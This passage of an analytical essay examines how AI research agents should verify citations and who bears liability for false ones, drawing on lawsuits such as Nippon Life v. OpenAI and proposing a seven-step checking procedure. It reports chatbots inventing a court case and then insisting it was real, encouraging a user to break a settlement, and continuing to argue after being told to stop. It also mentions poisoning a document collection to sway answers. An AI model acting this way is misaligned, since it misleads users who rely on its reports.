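A reader can trust a cited claim only if the source supports it and is reliable. In their August survey, *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found no benchmark that traced a claim to its citation, then to the supporting passage, and then checked whether the source was reliable. The October studies don't fill this gap. Singha Roy and colleagues compared conclusions with the cited documents but didn't check whether those documents were reliable. Gracia tested whether models knew about corrections, but not whether agents looked for them while writing a report.

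Testing each check separately can mislead readers about which one matters most. Among 1,000 citations from the commercial models in Onweller and colleagues' study, up to 59 links would be dead and about 230 to 610 claims would lack factual support. If all 1,000 were to randomly chosen journal articles, perhaps two would be to retracted papers. Lack of support looks like by far the biggest problem, but nobody has counted the citations to findings that later research has contradicted, and retracted papers are more common in some fields than others.

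A source can also be unreliable because someone wrote it to mislead AI systems. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which planting a handful of passages in a document collection changed an AI system's answers about 90% of the time. An agent that quoted such a passage accurately would pass both the existence and support checks.

Researchers could build a fuller test from existing parts. They could ask agents about topics with known retractions and reversed findings, run Onweller and colleagues' checks on the reports, and look up every cited paper in the Retraction Watch database. Experts would still have to judge which findings later work had overturned, as Hellyer did for court cases by reading the citing opinions himself. To learn where an agent went wrong, researchers would also need its logs. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% had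 public random seeds or activity records, which are needed to reproduce a run.

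## What duties follow for research agents

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the opposing lawyers had a reason to look up the cases, and the judge could fine the lawyer who had signed the brief under a federal rule. Most readers of a research agent's report have little such protection, so requiring someone to check the sources may not be enough.

### What makes the lawyer's duty workable

Lawyers can look up their sources and use citators to see how later courts treated them. A named person signs each filing, an opponent gains by finding a mistake in it, and a judge can punish the signer. These five conditions hold to different degrees in other fields. No published study seems to have compared fields on these conditions, so the entries below are judgments.

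| Condition | Law | Medicine | General business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources a reader can look up | Mostly, though free collections have gaps | Mostly, though many full papers cost money | Company filings, yes; market reports, often not |
| Index of later treatment | Yes, by subscription | For retractions and corrections only | No general one |
| Named signer | For court filings | The clinician, if there is one | Seldom for an internal report |
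| Opponent with a reason to check | In a lawsuit | Not usually | In a dispute or a negotiation |
| Penalty | Sanctions, discipline, malpractice | Discipline and malpractice, usually after harm | A bad decision, if anyone traces it to the report |

Several of these conditions come from litigation rather than from law itself. If an agent writes a memo on whether a client should sign a lease, no opposing lawyer reads it, and the agent may not have a citator.

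Medicine has good identifiers for papers and a public database of retractions, so an agent can do some checks with less effort than in law. But a patient who asks a chatbot directly has no clinician to catch a mistake. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Demir cites a study in which most of the models tested on medical questions struggled to recognize when the correct answer was missing.

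Business reports have the weakest checks on citations. Suppose an agent reports a market size and cites a page that doesn't contain it, and a company opens a factory partly because of that figure. If the factory fails three years later, managers can blame prices, competitors or the weather, and may never check the citation.

The lack of an opponent probably matters most, because a signer has little reason to fear a penalty if nobody looks for errors. If no opponent will read the report, someone has to check it as an opponent would before delivery.

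### Who should answer for a false citation

Responsibility could fall on the user who relies on the output, the deployer that puts the agent to use for others, or the developer that built the agent or its model.

The argument for holding the user responsible is that only the user knows what the answer is for. A false citation that is harmless in a list of leads can be serious in a brief. Holding the user responsible also spares judges from investigating software. Courts apply this reasoning to people without lawyers too. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, describes a January 2026 appeal in which the Seventh Circuit declined to sanction a pro se litigant suspected of citing AI-invented cases, but wrote that such litigants must still "shoulder responsibility" for accuracy. The weakness of this approach is that a person who can't afford a citator may be unable to do the validity check, whatever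 the penalty.

Deployers control more of the process, including which databases the agent can search, whether it must open the documents it cites, and whether readers see the supporting passages. Singha Roy and colleagues more than halved overconfident conclusions by giving models full documents and better instructions, which few users could arrange. DLA Piper (2026) describes German and Canadian decisions holding companies responsible for statements by chatbots on their own websites, and thinks companies may not be able to avoid liability by blaming a vendor. The German case is on appeal, and neither decision came from a high-level court. A small deployer may also have little idea why a model fails and no power to fix it.

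A developer can fix a fault for every user at once, and it can measure error rates that no single user would notice. Beginners naturally check a case by asking the chatbot whether it is real, and the developer's chatbot can answer wrongly. In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, Eran Kahana argues that the underlying problem is what a company designs a system to do and to refuse. But a developer can't know how people will use each answer. If it had to pay for every false statement about the law, it might make its chatbot refuse legal questions, and people who can't afford a lawyer would lose the most.

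Dividing responsibility according to what each party controls seems fairest, though none of these sources proposes it. Users would be responsible for relying on sources they could have read and didn't. Deployers would be responsible for making sure that the checks ran and that the report describes them truthfully. Developers would be responsible for their claims about their products, and for known faults they could have fixed at reasonable cost. More than one party could be at fault for the same citation. This is compatible with a California statute that DLA Piper describes, which bars defendants from arguing that AI "autonomously caused the harm" but lets them present evidence about each party's share of the fault.

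### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

The best-known US suit against a developer over AI-drafted filings began in Chicago on March 4, 2026. According to the complaint by Nippon Life (2026), Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim with the company in January 2024, and the court closed her case permanently. A year later, her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen it. She gave his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was, and she fired her lawyers.

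Nippon alleges that she then used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, which the judge denied, and dozens of papers in a second lawsuit. One of them cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, 944 F. Supp. 2d 602, 609 (D.S.C. 2013). Nippon found no case with that name and citation. Page 602 falls within a Tennessee decision about overtime pay, and page 609 within another about job discrimination. Asked whether it was familiar with *Carr*, ChatGPT replied that it was and summarized the case. (The complaint has a citation error of its own: it dates *Park v. Kim*, a 2024 decision about a lawyer's fake citation, to 2025.)

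Nippon claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, practiced law without a license, and aided an abuse of the court process. It is seeking $10.3 million, according to Stanford Law School. None of these claims would make a developer liable just because its product produced a false citation. Nippon could win because ChatGPT encouraged Dela Torre to break her settlement, and its case would be much the same if every citation had been correct.

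OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the suit. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill, and that Dela Torre was responsible for the arguments she filed, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It added that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge or intent that two of the claims require. Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool. Nippon has also pointed to OpenAI's own report on a security incident, which described AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

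Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, thinks OpenAI is inconsistent when it praises ChatGPT's help with legal work but describes it as a program that predicts words. But the two positions are compatible, since a law book also helps people without intending anything. Nippon has a better argument, which is that ChatGPT read the lawyer's letter and gave advice about it, as no book can. Pierga points out that a person who did this without a license would probably have been practicing law illegally.

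Kalish also notes that Nippon sued under an Illinois licensing statute from the 1800s that was written for individuals, although a 1917 statute prohibits corporations from providing legal services. OpenAI could therefore win on the wording of the older statute, leaving the broader question open. The case was still pending on October 9, 2026.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a user's lawsuit over a chatbot's false answer. The chatbot had invented a campus of a real university, insisted that it existed, and promised the user ¥100,000 if the answer was wrong. According to Sixth Tone, the court treated the answer as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault and harm. Song and Wang report that the court found the company had taken reasonable care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and warning users about errors. Nobody appealed, so the judgment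 is final, according to Gowling WLG.

Under a standard like this, a developer's duty could grow as checks become common. If most research agents checked their links before delivery, a company that skipped the check would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care. The Hangzhou court didn't hold this, and a US court wouldn't have to follow its ruling.

### What terms of service change

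OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to check output for accuracy before using or sharing it. Users accept that they rely on it at their "sole risk", and most disputes must go to arbitration. As far as local law allows, the terms cap damages at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous twelve months. Vaquill found a median sanction of $3,000 for lawyers, so a free user sanctioned that amount could recover at most $100 under the cap.

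In October 2025 OpenAI changed its usage policies to forbid using its services for tailored legal advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Nippon's complaint treats this as a new prohibition, but Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) describes it as mostly a change in wording and reports that ChatGPT still drafted contracts when asked. The lawyer Oliver Roberts told Bloomberg Government that the change shifts liability to users and will mainly hurt people without lawyers, who will keep asking for legal advice. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, said it also makes malpractice claims harder, because they require some kind of agreement to give legal advice.

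Deployers get similar terms. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer "solely responsible" for using the outputs and evaluating their accuracy. But its *Service terms* (2026) promise, with exceptions, to cover customers of its programming interface when someone claims that output infringes intellectual property. A developer could make the same kind of promise about citations that its product marks as verified.

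These contracts bind the company and its customers, but they can't by themselves take away the rights of someone who never agreed to them. Nippon is suing OpenAI over what Dela Torre did to it using ChatGPT, so Dela Torre's acceptance of the terms doesn't prevent the suit. OpenAI's terms do require business users to reimburse it for outsiders' claims arising from their use, so a company that deploys an agent could have to pay for a lawsuit against the developer. That clause covers only businesses and organizations, so it doesn't apply to Dela Torre, who used ChatGPT as an individual.

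### A checking procedure

Several published proposals cover parts of the job, including the automatic checkers of Liu and colleagues and the minimum checks that Rodriguez proposes for court filings. Ding and colleagues' reporting checklist for research agents pairs each item a developer should disclose with the failure that disclosing it would help expose.

The seven steps below are inferred from these proposals, lawyers' cite-checking routine and the experiments on agents. Nobody appears to have tested them together. The agent first has to establish which place and date the question concerns.

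1. **Resolve the citation.** Look up the volume and page, the paper's identifier or the web address, and compare the name, court or author, and year with what the citation claims. A model's memory of the source doesn't count.

2. **Open the source.** A search snippet isn't enough. If only the abstract is available, the agent should say so.

3. **Match the claim to a passage.** Copy the supporting passage and use ordinary software to confirm that those words appear in the source. Then have a model judge whether the passage supports the whole claim, and whether it comes from the court or from a dissent or a party's argument.

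4. **Search for later treatment.** In law, this means a citator if the agent may use one, and otherwise later decisions and amendments on the same point. In medicine, it means retractions, corrections, and newer trials and reviews. Searching only for the source's name would miss a later decision or study that contradicts it without mentioning it.

5. **Record the date and result.** The record should include the passage, the databases searched and the latest date they cover. Ding and colleagues point out that the "Robot Scientist" systems of two decades ago kept machine-readable records of their hypotheses and where their information came from, which made each claim auditable.

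6. **Abstain or flag when a step fails.** If the citation leads to a different case, the agent should remove it and look for another source. If the source is real but behind a paywall, the agent can mention it as unread. Demir cites a study in which most models produced legal arguments even after researchers told them to stop if there was no factual basis. Software outside the model should therefore keep unchecked claims from entering the report unmarked.

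7. **Check again before delivery.** Rewriting can make a supported sentence too strong or separate it from its citation, so the agent should repeat the third step on the final wording. It should also repeat the search for later treatment if days or weeks have passed.

### Starting from *Chevron*

Suppose someone asks a research agent on December 4, 2026, whether a US federal court must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The agent finds *Chevron* first and drafts the answer "yes".

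| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Resolve | 467 U.S. 837 leads to *Chevron*, decided in 1984 |
| Open | The agent retrieves the full opinion |
| Match | Pages 842–43 support the draft |
| Later treatment | *Loper Bright* (2024) overruled this rule but left earlier rulings on particular agency actions in place |
| Record | Both passages, the database, its coverage date, and December 4, 2026 |
| Abstain or flag | The draft fails as a statement of current law, so the agent withdraws it |

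The new answer rests on *Loper Bright*, so the agent has to start again with that case. A first attempt might read "courts now ignore what agencies think". This would fail the third step, because the Supreme Court also wrote that an agency's view can help a court interpret a statute, and that courts must respect discretion Congress has validly given to an agency. A better version would be:

> No. Since June 28, 2024, federal courts have had to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, though an agency's view may inform them and Congress can give an agency discretion. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, 603 U.S. 369, 412–13 (2024) (overruling *Chevron*). Courts still defer, within limits, to agencies' readings of their own regulations. I searched later decisions in CourtListener on December 4, 2026, but did not consult a commercial citator.

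Just before delivering its answer, the agent compares the wording with the passages it cites and repeats the search. In the last sentence of the answer, it tells a lawyer which check remains.

If the agent's database ended in 2023, the search would find plenty of criticism of *Chevron* but not the decision overruling it. The agent could still see from the coverage date that the search missed the last three years, so it should look elsewhere or flag the answer. If the user had instead asked what rule federal courts applied in 2010, *Chevron* would be the right case to cite.

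### Cost and fields without a citator

These steps cost money and take time, but the model's part can be very cheap. Demir paid about 66 cents per 1,000 questions for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most expensive model in the test. At that rate, asking one question about each of 40 citations would cost less than three cents. That price covers judging short excerpts but not finding and reading whole documents.

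People's time is likely to cost more. Liu and colleagues' GPT-5 agent would produce about 16 false warnings for 40 good citations, at its measured false-alarm rate. If each took five minutes to clear up, a reviewer would spend 80 minutes on them. Claude Code would produce about three, which would take the reviewer 15 minutes, though it missed more real errors. A deployer can reduce the work by running the automatic checks on every citation and saving human review for claims that could change the reader's decision. A treatment recommendation needs more checking than a list of ideas for a meeting.

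In a field with no citator, an agent should still search for problems with a source, but it can't honestly report that the source is still valid. It can report that it found no retraction, correction or contrary study in particular databases on a particular date. For a business figure, it can look for a newer edition or a restated account. These searches are weaker than a good citator report, and the agent should make that clear to the reader.

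### Checkers that share the writer's errors

A model that checks its own false sentence may approve it for the same reason it wrote it. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent's criticism of its own work isn't necessarily independent. They cite ChemCrow, a chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. ChatGPT failed in a similar way when it confirmed *Carr*.

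A second model helps, but Demir's results show that two models can agree on a wrong holding, so the procedure uses ordinary software wherever it can. Database lookups and searches for the exact words of a quotation don't depend on what a model remembers. Judging whether those words support the claim is harder to protect from mistakes the models share.

Two published sources can share an error too. RTÉ and Pierga both describe Dela Torre as a former Nippon employee. According to the complaint, she worked for Nippon Express USA, which held an insurance policy from Nippon Life. An agent would have found the mistake by opening the complaint, but not by comparing the two articles.

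### When sign-off only moves the blame

A deployer may try to address this by having a person approve each report. If a report has 60 citations and each takes 15 minutes to check, a full review takes 15 hours. A reviewer given one hour can check four citations and has to trust the other 56. The reviewer's approval then gives the deployer someone to blame for errors in those 56 citations, but it doesn't make them more reliable.

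The objection is right about this kind of sign-off. Signing worked for lawyers partly because a lawyer could find and read the cases, and could refuse to file the brief. Reviewers of agents' reports need the same access and authority, and enough time. The deployer can shorten the review by showing the supporting passage and the result of the later-treatment search beside each claim. If that cut the average check to two minutes, the same review would take two hours. Reviewers could also sign only for the claims they had checked, with the rest marked as unreviewed.

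People without lawyers often lack both the time and the databases to check citations, and asking them to accept the risk in a contract doesn't change that. For them, more of the duty should fall on the deployer, which can run the checks and withhold citations that fail. Liu and colleagues cite courts' view that opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges are badly placed to do the checking that filers skip, so it shouldn't be left to them either.

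A deployer can test whether its reviewers check citations by planting a few false ones in internal drafts and removing them before delivery. If reviewers keep approving those drafts, the deployer has learned that their signatures don't protect the reader, and it should take responsibility for the report as if nobody had signed it.
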